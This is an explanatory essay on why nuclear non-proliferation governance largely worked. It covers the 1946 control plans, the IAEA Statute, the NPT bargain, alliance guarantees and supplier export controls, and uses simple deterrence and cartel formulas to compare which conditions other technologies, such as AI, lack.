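# The conditions that let nuclear governance work, and which of them other technologies lack

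## The seven conditions and the record they are meant to explain

Nuclear governance means the treaties, agencies, national laws and private arrangements that have developed around nuclear technology since 1945. Its best-known aim is non-proliferation, or preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation has gone well compared with what officials feared in the early 1960s.

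The record is usually measured against a warning by John F. Kennedy. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers, then four, might reach ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the weapons. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) puts their combined stock at 12,187 warheads in January, almost 86 per cent of it American or Russian. The spread has also been slow. According to the dates in Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry *Proliferation, Nuclear*, five of the nine had tested a weapon by the end of 1964, followed by India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Most observers believe that Israel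 has had weapons since the 1960s.

Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, traces Kennedy's number to a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given the president a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The list was fairly accurate, since four of the eight eventually built one. But McNamara went wrong in expecting costs to fall by a factor of two to five and many more countries to follow. The CIA made a similar mistake after India's test, when it listed ten potential newcomers. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since.

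Good governance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between forecast and outcome. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and he made his forecast conditional on failing to get one; a partial ban followed within months. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts from the start of the Cold War onwards and found them persistently inaccurate, usually because they were too pessimistic. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that a state able to build a bomb would build one. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that US experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a single picture of the nuclear past and future that narrowed the policies they could imagine. If the forecasts were too high to begin with, some of the gap between 25 and nine is due to forecasting error rather than treaties.

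A count of the states that actually considered or sought nuclear weapons is a better baseline. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) finds that some 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. (A summary from the paper's co-publisher gives 16 launches instead of 17.) So 14 or 15 states stopped before they had a programme, and six or seven gave up or failed after starting one. Most of the states that stopped did so when an inspector would have had little to find. That fits Robichaud's view that the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them.

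The tenth state on Bleek's count is South Africa, which built six weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and scrapped them in 1990–91. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, calls it the only state to have dismantled an arsenal of its own making. The count of ten leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they inherited their weapons and never built any. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left some 29,000 nuclear weapons spread over those three countries and Russia, according to Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

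### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of nuclear governance depends on how hard these materials are to make.

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Enrichment plants, which today mostly use gas centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low enriched uranium. Above 20 per cent the material counts as highly enriched, although Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that a practical warhead needs 80 per cent or more. The same kind of machine can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. Plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, forms inside a reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates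 it chemically from the spent fuel. The fuel cycle, which runs from the uranium mine to the storage or reprocessing of spent fuel, therefore has two especially sensitive points, enrichment and reprocessing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activity, plans around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think these amounts are too high and say that even a beginner could build a bomb with less.

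Inspection is easier because the quantity of each isotope stays constant outside a reactor, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to equal what leaves in the product and the waste. It also helps that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale is expensive, at least a few hundred million dollars by Acton's estimate.

How much cost and size continue to help governance depends on the technology. In 2009, GE Hitachi applied for a licence for a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, and promoted it as smaller and less energy-intensive than a centrifuge plant. Those same features might make a secret copy harder to find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant in 2012 without examining this risk. According to Acton, GE Hitachi itself was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that had tried to assess the proliferation risk. Its paper was reportedly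 seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

### Three systems that share one technology

People often speak of "nuclear governance" as one success. It is really three systems, and they work against different dangers.

Non-proliferation deals with governments. The state under suspicion owns or licenses the plants, so nobody can deny it access. Other states can only watch what it does and react. The IAEA uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material is not going to weapons. The rules are mostly legally binding and nearly universal.

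Security against theft is aimed mainly at terrorists and criminals. Most specialists agree that such groups cannot make fissile material themselves, so the task is to keep existing material from them, with guards, barriers and plans for recovering anything stolen. The rules are a patchwork, mostly non-binding, and governments regard security as their own business. Acton attributes this partly to the Cold War, when the superpowers worried more about new nuclear states than about terrorists, and a security treaty would have obliged them to accept outside oversight of their own sites. Security and safeguards remain so separate that an IAEA inspector who notices a weakness in a plant's protection during a safeguards visit may not officially report it.

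Reactor safety aims to prevent accidental releases of radiation, so it has no adversary. Responsibility for it falls to national regulators, plant operators and, in the United States, an insurer that the operators own. Only this system uses insurance. Insurers do not enforce weapons treaties and contributed nothing to the non-proliferation record, though writers who propose insurance for other technologies sometimes cite that record in support.

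### The seven conditions

Seven features recur when writers explain why some part of this worked.

1. Central authority. One recognised body sets the standard and does the checking. For weapons this is the IAEA, which dates from 1957, with national governments licensing every facility beneath it.
2. Few actors and suppliers. In Acton's count of 2016, only 15 states operated enrichment or reprocessing plants, and vendors from seven countries made up the international market for power reactors.
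3. A bargain backed by the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the spread to stop and leaned on their own allies. The NPT, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, gave the other states something in return.
4. Controllable material. Without highly enriched uranium or plutonium there is no bomb, and both come out of plants that are expensive and hard to build.
5. Measurable activity. An inspector can weigh and sample nuclear material and compare the result with the books.
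6. Insurance-backed enforcement. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the reactor, and can charge more or refuse cover. This condition concerns reactor safety only.
7. A stable threat. The danger has kept roughly the same shape for decades, so rules that negotiators wrote around two materials and two processes have stayed relevant.

The list is a composite, and other authors group the factors differently. Robichaud lists four: security guarantees to allies, international controls, pressure on violators, and a global norm against acquiring the weapons. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) lists three: treaties, US commitments to allies, and penalties such as sanctions. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains the spread of weapons largely through suppliers, buyers and "thwarters",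 meaning the superpowers when they blocked a sale.

The closest match to these seven is in Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a RAND study that compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His summary also names seven traits:

- the resources a developer needs
- whether use is mainly public or private
- the security risks
- how far people agree on those risks
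- whether there are physical assets to control
- whether a community of shared interests can form
- whether public or private governance suits the technology better

Vermeer's list omits insurance and does not include a central authority as such. He also presents his traits as ways in which technologies differ, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused the nuclear outcome. Critics of the comparison with AI point to similar traits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and reports the differences that critics name: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the development, people disagree about the risks, and it changes fast.

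The seven conditions leave out the norm, which Robichaud thinks may matter more than his other three factors. Most of the seven bear on whether a state could get away with building a bomb. They explain less about why so many states never wanted to try, even though, by Bleek's figures, most of the states that stopped did so before trying to build one.

### When cheating does not pay

Safeguards cannot physically stop a state from misusing its own material. They resemble a burglar alarm more than a door lock, in a comparison that Acton repeats, and an alarm deters only if the burglar expects someone to come. Acton puts this as two things, the perceived chance of being caught and the expected consequences. It helps to split the consequences in two. Let p be the chance of timely detection, meaning detection early enough for others to act before there is a bomb. Let q be the chance of punishment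 once others have detected the cheating, C the cost of that punishment to the cheater, and G the gain from cheating, net of the expense of the programme. Enforcement is credible when

p × q × C > G

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only show how the terms interact.

| Case | p | q | C | p × q × C | G | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 300 | 60 | 100 | No |
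| Better inspection | 0.9 | 0.4 | 300 | 108 | 100 | Yes |
| Firmer punishment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 300 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| An ally's security guarantee | 0.5 | 0.4 | 300 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Perfect inspection, weak resolve | 1.0 | 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 100 | No |

Because the three terms on the left multiply, a very low value for one can offset high values for the others. In the last row, inspectors catch every cheat, but cheating is still worthwhile. North Korea is the obvious real example. Acton notes that the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement more than a decade before its first nuclear test in 2006.

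The simple formula assumes that a punished cheater keeps the bomb. If punishment also ends the programme, for example through an air strike or a negotiated surrender of the plants, the cheater loses G as well, and the test becomes p × q × (C + G) > G. The last row then comes to 120 against 100, so the state is deterred. Deterrence can therefore depend on whether punishment means sanctions that a government can endure or something that takes the capability away.

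The conditions affect different terms. Controllable material and measurable activity raise p, and a stable threat keeps p from falling because inspectors keep looking for the right thing. Central authority raises p by giving inspectors access, and probably raises q a little, because a formal finding of non-compliance is harder to ignore than one government's accusation. Having few actors and suppliers makes unusual purchases easier to notice. It also makes the programme more expensive, which lowers G. The great-power bargain has the largest effect on q and C, and it lowers G where an alliance gives a state the protection it might otherwise seek from a bomb. Insurance changes none of these terms for a weapons programme.

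Civil nuclear power makes cheating technically easier. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that it also raises p, by making a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, and C, by making sanctions more damaging to the state. On this argument, the old fear that reactors would spread the bomb was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because the people who held it built the controls.

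All of these terms can change. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues expected allies' falling trust in the United States to make a bomb more attractive, workarounds to weaken sanctions, and rivalry among Washington, Moscow and Beijing to hinder joint action. In the terms used here, G rises while C and q fall, and better inspection can offset only part of these changes.

The inequality also assumes that a government weighs known stakes, and some governments fit that assumption badly. The research that Brewer and colleagues review links the pursuit of weapons to personalist dictators and to leaders who combine fear of an enemy with intense national pride. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb. Hardly any sanction that other states would really impose is large enough to deter a leader who sets G that high.

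## From a world atomic authority to an inspecting agency, 1945 to 1957

The IAEA inspects plants that belong to states or their companies. American planners considered this arrangement in 1946, more than a decade before the agency existed, and decided it would fail. They proposed instead that an international body own the dangerous plants.

The proposal followed a declaration of November 1945, in which the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy and said that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the weapons. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out the details. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist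 J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

### The case against inspecting national plants

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the physical fact that much of the work that leads to a power reactor also leads to a bomb. If a country promises to use its plants only for power, an inspector has to judge what each plant is really for. Neighbours who doubt that judgement then have a reason to start their own secret programmes.

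Inspection also faced practical objections. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would have to know as much as the operators, who might be hiding new methods, because they could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they didn't know. One enrichment plant of a type then in use would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors, with the right to question staff of every rank. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith.

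Their remedy was to make the activity itself illegal for nations, whatever its purpose. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical isotopes, research reactors and some power reactors, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. A uranium mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority was therefore a way to raise p, the chance of timely detection discussed in the last section, without a large number of inspectors.

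Later experience supports only part of this argument. The consultants called the chances of safety "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves. Nations have done so for eighty years, and only nine of them have the bomb, which counts against the prediction. This doesn't prove that inspection worked, since most countries never built a dangerous plant or tried to get a weapon. The consultants were right about ambiguity, because a state may lawfully run an enrichment plant under inspection, and other governments can then only argue about its intentions.

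Some of their technical assumptions held up better than others. They expected uranium to remain indispensable for at least a decade or two, and it still is. They also warned that the size of the American enrichment plants was "not a law of nature", and centrifuges have since proved them right. They feared a control body that knew less than the operator, and US regulators came close to that in 2012 when they licensed a laser enrichment plant without studying the proliferation risk.

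They had less success with "denaturing", the idea that adding another isotope would make reactor fuel useless for bombs. They admitted that a state could undo it with enough effort, but much of the licensed, national half of their scheme relied on it. Critics objected almost at once. On 9 April the State Department announced in a press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had already convened scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the idea misguided and think its failure was plausibly foreseeable. Low enriched uranium is in effect denatured, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further, but no comparable dilution works for plutonium.

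The plan would also have created a new risk. To reassure everyone, the Authority was to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". It would have had to generate about half of all nuclear power, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one more from a dangerous reactor that made the fuel. Many countries would therefore have had an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor on their soil, run by foreigners and open to seizure. Most countries today have neither, so it isn't obvious that the Authority would have made the world safer.

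### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, after rewriting it in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

The first change was to make punishment automatic. The speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for penalties fixed in advance for offences such as holding a bomb, separating weapons material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. It also called for barring the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to protect an offender. Baruch wanted to avoid lengthy debate because he thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Acheson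 and Lilienthal had recommended.

The second was the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and punishments were working, but a survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, would come near the start. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union held two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

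This problem predated Baruch's plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also began with raw materials, and Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up the weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko put forward a plan that reversed the order.

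| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, with a larger role for private firms in mining and refining | States keep them |
| American bombs | Timing left open | Disposal after controls work | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Other states act, alone or together | Penalties fixed in advance, no veto | Each state punishes under its own law, and the veto stays |

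On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States held the majority. The Soviet Union had reason to fear being outvoted. When the UN commission adopted its report on 30 December, the vote was 10-0, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

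### Competing explanations of the failure

Many people at the time blamed the veto clause. Time reported that delegates were privately calling it "unrealistic" soon after Baruch's speech. Yet Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. The chance of punishment (q in the earlier notation) depended on whether anyone would fight the Soviet Union. On this view, either side could have given way on the veto without losing much. Neither did, which suggests that their main disagreement was about something else.

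Another explanation is that Stalin would never have signed. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* follows his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, through the autumn of 1946. Their position shifted in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The change may have been mostly for show, because a Soviet scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that Moscow looked weak for seeming to oppose verification altogether. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But such a late recollection isn't proof, and neither is the crash programme, which a leader who merely expected negotiations to fail would also have started.

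American commitment was also doubtful. The United States was demobilising quickly, and its government saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, as the US energy department's history at OSTI explains. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The explanation that requires the least guessing about motives is that inspection itself was the obstacle. Any scheme open enough to assure the United States that there was no secret Soviet programme would have exposed Soviet territory to foreigners, which Stalin saw as a threat in its own right. Even sincere negotiators would have faced this problem. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They acknowledge relying mainly on American sources, so their account of Soviet motives is less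 secure than the rest.

### Monopoly at home

While the plan for a world authority was failing, governments were building national ones. The US Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made the federal government the owner of all fissile material in the country and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act moved control from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the UN body of the same name. This Commission did in the United States much of what the consultants had wanted an international authority to do worldwide. France had set up its own state commission in October 1945, and the Soviet programme was a state monopoly from the start.

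The 1946 Act made secrecy the default for information about weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was restricted from the moment anyone produced it until the Commission released it. Many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" to protect, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial.

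Secrecy had odd results before and after the Act. In August 1945 the government published an official primer on the bomb, the Smyth Report, partly to set limits on what people could discuss. Soviet officials had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had a reference to a problem in the plutonium reactors cut from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions. American officers often knew too little about their own arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a war plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

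The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain, despite a wartime agreement to share the work. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Secrecy may have slowed other countries, but it did not stop Britain or the Soviet Union. Government ownership of the material has proved a more durable form of control.

In 1954 Congress loosened the government's monopoly with a new Atomic Energy Act. Companies could now build, own and run reactors, but only with a licence from the Commission. The government kept title to the fissile material and leased it to them until 1964, when another law let them own it. The 1954 Act also let the United States supply other countries if they signed agreements not to use the help for weapons. Private operators still worried about the cost of an accident, so Congress limited their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

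### Atoms for Peace and the 1957 Statute

International work on nuclear governance resumed in December 1953 with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. He proposed that governments give some uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful use. Governments could accept this far more easily than the 1946 plans because it did not require them to disarm or give up any nuclear plants.

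The Soviet government objected in 1954 that power reactors would make material for bombs, but it joined the negotiations, partly to keep the United States from dominating civil nuclear energy abroad. It then supported India and other developing countries when they resisted safeguards. A conference at UN headquarters approved the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) in October 1956, and it took effect the following July.

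The IAEA's Statute retains the idea of a fuel bank and even requires the agency to avoid storing too much material in any one region. But contributions of material are optional, and the agency never received large stocks. The checking provisions, which work in five steps, became more important.

1. A state agrees to safeguards. The agency can apply them to projects it assists, to a deal between countries if the parties ask, and to a state's other nuclear activities if that state asks. Joining the agency does not by itself open a single plant to inspection.
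2. Once safeguards apply, the agency can examine plant designs, require records and send inspectors, after consulting the state about whom it sends. Inspectors may go at any time to the places, data and people connected with the safeguarded material.
3. An inspector who finds non-compliance reports it to the Director General, who has to pass the report to the Board of Governors.
4. The Board, which now has 35 member governments and had fewer in 1957, decides by simple majority whether the state has broken its undertaking. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology have reserved seats, but none has a veto. Under Article XII of the Statute, the Board then calls on the state to correct the breach at once and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
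5. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. Only the General Conference, in which every member has one vote, can suspend the state's membership rights, and that takes a two-thirds majority.

At each step the agency depends on governments. An inspector who finds a locked gate can report it but cannot force it open, and the Statute requires "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had suggested that their Authority might take its evidence to the International Court and ask the Court to request access to a suspect site, but the Statute provides no such procedure.

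The penalties are also light. Losing the agency's help means little to a state that never needed it. Sanctions or force have to come from the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Board has since referred several cases to the Council. Safeguards do not bind states that have not consented to them. In 1957 those states included the three countries with nuclear weapons, which had no duty under the Statute to open their own plants.

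### How central the authority was

By 1957, the main nuclear states had central authority over fissile material at home. Each government could say who held the material on its territory, because it owned the material or had licensed the holder. This also helped the IAEA, since an inspector could deal with one responsible government instead of many separate firms. Central authority between states was much weaker, because the agency owned almost no fissile material and did not license anyone to hold it.

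The result was closer to a Soviet proposal of June 1947 than to either American plan of 1946. The Soviet proposal would have left plants in national hands under periodic international inspection. The result was also close to the arrangement that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had rejected. Its main weakness was that inspection required a state's consent. A state could request inspection, but only a further treaty could make accepting it an obligation to other states.

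## The treaty bargain and the suppliers' controls, 1958 to today

The NPT made inspection a duty that most states owe to each other. The idea of such a treaty dates from 1958, when Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to look for a way to stop nuclear weapons spreading. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and other states would not acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union then took almost seven years to agree on a text.

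### Why Washington and Moscow came to agree

Both governments had found that an ally with a bomb is harder to control. Soviet engineers had helped China's weapons programme until Moscow cut off the help around 1960, and by the time China tested a bomb in 1964 the two countries were rivals. France tested in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. A new nuclear power might also start a war that its protector would have to join.

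Civil reactors made the spread of nuclear weapons look like an urgent problem. By 1966 five countries were running or building power reactors, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a history of the negotiations. Forecasters expected the world's reactors to be making enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day by 1985.

The main obstacle was West Germany, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep from getting its own bomb. The United States was discussing with its NATO allies a "multilateral force", a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. American supporters hoped that a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, while Soviet officials thought it would bring West Germany closer to one.

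The United States and the Soviet Union wrote their first drafts of the treaty in 1965. The American draft banned transfers to the "national control" of a non-nuclear country, which left room for a jointly owned force. The Soviet draft ruled out giving control of the weapons to an ally's troops, even under joint command, and had no provision for safeguards. In March 1966 the United States stressed that it would always keep a veto over the use of its weapons, but Soviet negotiators replied that a veto was not enough.

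Private talks that autumn produced a compromise that depended partly on what the treaty left out. The treaty bans nuclear states from transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone, which ruled out a jointly owned fleet. It does not mention American bombs that stay under American control on allied soil. The United States told its allies that it could keep stationing such bombs and planning their use with NATO. It shared these interpretations with the Soviet Union, which did not challenge them.

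The two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and revised them several times as other countries objected. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and 62 states signed that day. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate put off its vote until March 1969, when it approved the treaty. The NPT took effect in March 1970, so the shared interest behind it had evidently survived the invasion.

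### What the treaty exchanges

The main terms, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy published by the UN's disarmament office, are these:

| Article | Who owes the duty or holds the right | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nobody nuclear weapons or control over them, and do not help other states to get them |
| II | All other members | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
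| III | Non-nuclear members, and all members as exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activity, and export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment, materials and information |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |

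The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, so India could join only by giving up its weapons. Any of the five can also block an amendment, which needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, every treaty member on the IAEA's board and a majority of all treaty members.

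Article III caused the most trouble with industrial countries. Five members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own regional inspection system, so the final text let states sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group. Many governments also feared a commercial disadvantage, because inspectors would visit their plants but not those of the nuclear powers. In December 1967 the United States offered to open all its nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China accepted some inspections in the 1980s. These inspections were meant to make the burden look fairer, and they reveal little about proliferation because these states are allowed to have weapons.

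Article IV leaves a larger gap because it protects peaceful nuclear energy without saying whether that includes enrichment and reprocessing. The ambiguity that worried the consultants of 1946 therefore remains. Under Article X, a member may also leave the treaty with three months' notice.

The non-nuclear states also wanted protection against nuclear attack, which the treaty does not provide. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a Security Council resolution and declared that they would seek immediate Council action to help a victim. But each of them could veto such action, so the promise gave little protection to a country that feared one of the three. In 1978 the United States added a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, except in response to an attack by a state allied or associated with a nuclear power.

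### What alliances added

States that depended on an ally could get a firmer promise of protection. Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes these arrangements as transactional, because a government had to give up its nuclear ambitions to be protected by NATO or the Soviet Union. He also cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt, which suggests that bargains within the alliances, as well as the public bargain in the NPT, restrained regional powers.

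South Korea in the 1970s shows how this worked. In 1969 President Nixon said that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and by 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme. To get plutonium for it, his government negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

The United States pressured South Korea by holding up financing for its second power reactor. In December 1975 the US ambassador asked whether Seoul was prepared to risk the whole partnership, including the military side. In return for restraint, the United States offered continued protection and help with civil nuclear power. South Korea, which had ratified the NPT in April 1975, cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

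In the notation used earlier, the American threat raised C, the cost of punishment, because South Korea depended on the United States for both its defence and its reactors. The promise lowered G, the gain from having a bomb. The suppliers also mattered, because Park's government could not build the plant alone and had to try to buy it abroad, where American officials could find out.

The case also shows that the effect can easily reverse. South Korea had started the programme partly because the United States had withdrawn troops earlier. When President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground forces, South Korean officials again spoke publicly about a nuclear option. Carter suspended most of the withdrawal in 1979.

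According to Högklint's *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (2025), Ukraine asked for a binding American guarantee when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 it instead received an "assurance" from the United States, Britain and Russia, essentially a non-binding statement that they would respect its sovereignty. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Högklint concludes that the present system rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that give them up.

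That probably overstates what Ukraine gave away. It did not have operational control of the warheads, and keeping them would have risked isolation, the loss of badly needed loans and a hostile Russian response. It isn't clear that Ukraine could have turned them into a working deterrent in time. But a government considering its own bomb may still take the simpler lesson from the invasion, which would raise G whether or not that lesson is right.

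### India's test and the trigger list

India never joined the NPT, and it got much of what it needed for a bomb from foreign suppliers. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. It separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974.

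The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The NPT already recognized that category. Article V promises members the benefits of such explosions, which were then expected to be useful for digging canals or mining. Canada rejected the explanation and stopped its nuclear cooperation with India.

Under Article III of the NPT, members already had to require safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material. The treaty does not list this equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began drawing up a list under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, and published it in September 1974. Their work was well advanced before India's test, so the list was only partly a response to the test.

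A trigger list works through export licences:

1. A foreign buyer orders an item, such as a reactor vessel or parts for a reprocessing plant.
2. The exporter's government checks whether the item is on the list.
3. If it is, the government refuses a licence unless the buyer's government accepts IAEA safeguards on the facility that will use the item and the nuclear material it handles.
4. If the buyer agrees, the sale goes ahead and inspectors gain access to a plant that they might otherwise never have seen.

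The list allows trade if the buyer accepts inspection, which raises p, the chance of timely detection, even in countries outside the NPT. But in 1974 a buyer had to accept inspection only of what it imported and could keep its other plants closed to inspectors.

France was also missing from Zangger's group because it did not join the NPT until 1992. After India's test, the United States brought together a wider set of exporters: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany. They began meeting in London in 1975, first as the "London Club" and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, added conditions on resale and a call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 the group agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities and to control "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary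 industrial uses. The group now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

### Why a cartel needs every supplier

The suppliers' controls resemble a cartel, except that members withhold goods for security reasons instead of raising the price. Such a cartel fails if one capable seller stays outside. Suppose n countries can supply an item and each independently refuses with probability r. The chance that a buyer finds at least one willing seller is

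1 − rⁿ

If each possible seller has a 95 per cent chance of refusing (r = 0.95), a buyer has a 30 per cent chance of success with seven sellers and a 54 per cent chance with 15. The refusal rate is invented, but seven and 15 match Acton's counts of countries that sell power reactors and countries that operate enrichment or reprocessing plants. If one outsider always agrees to sell, the buyer is certain to succeed, however strict the other sellers are.

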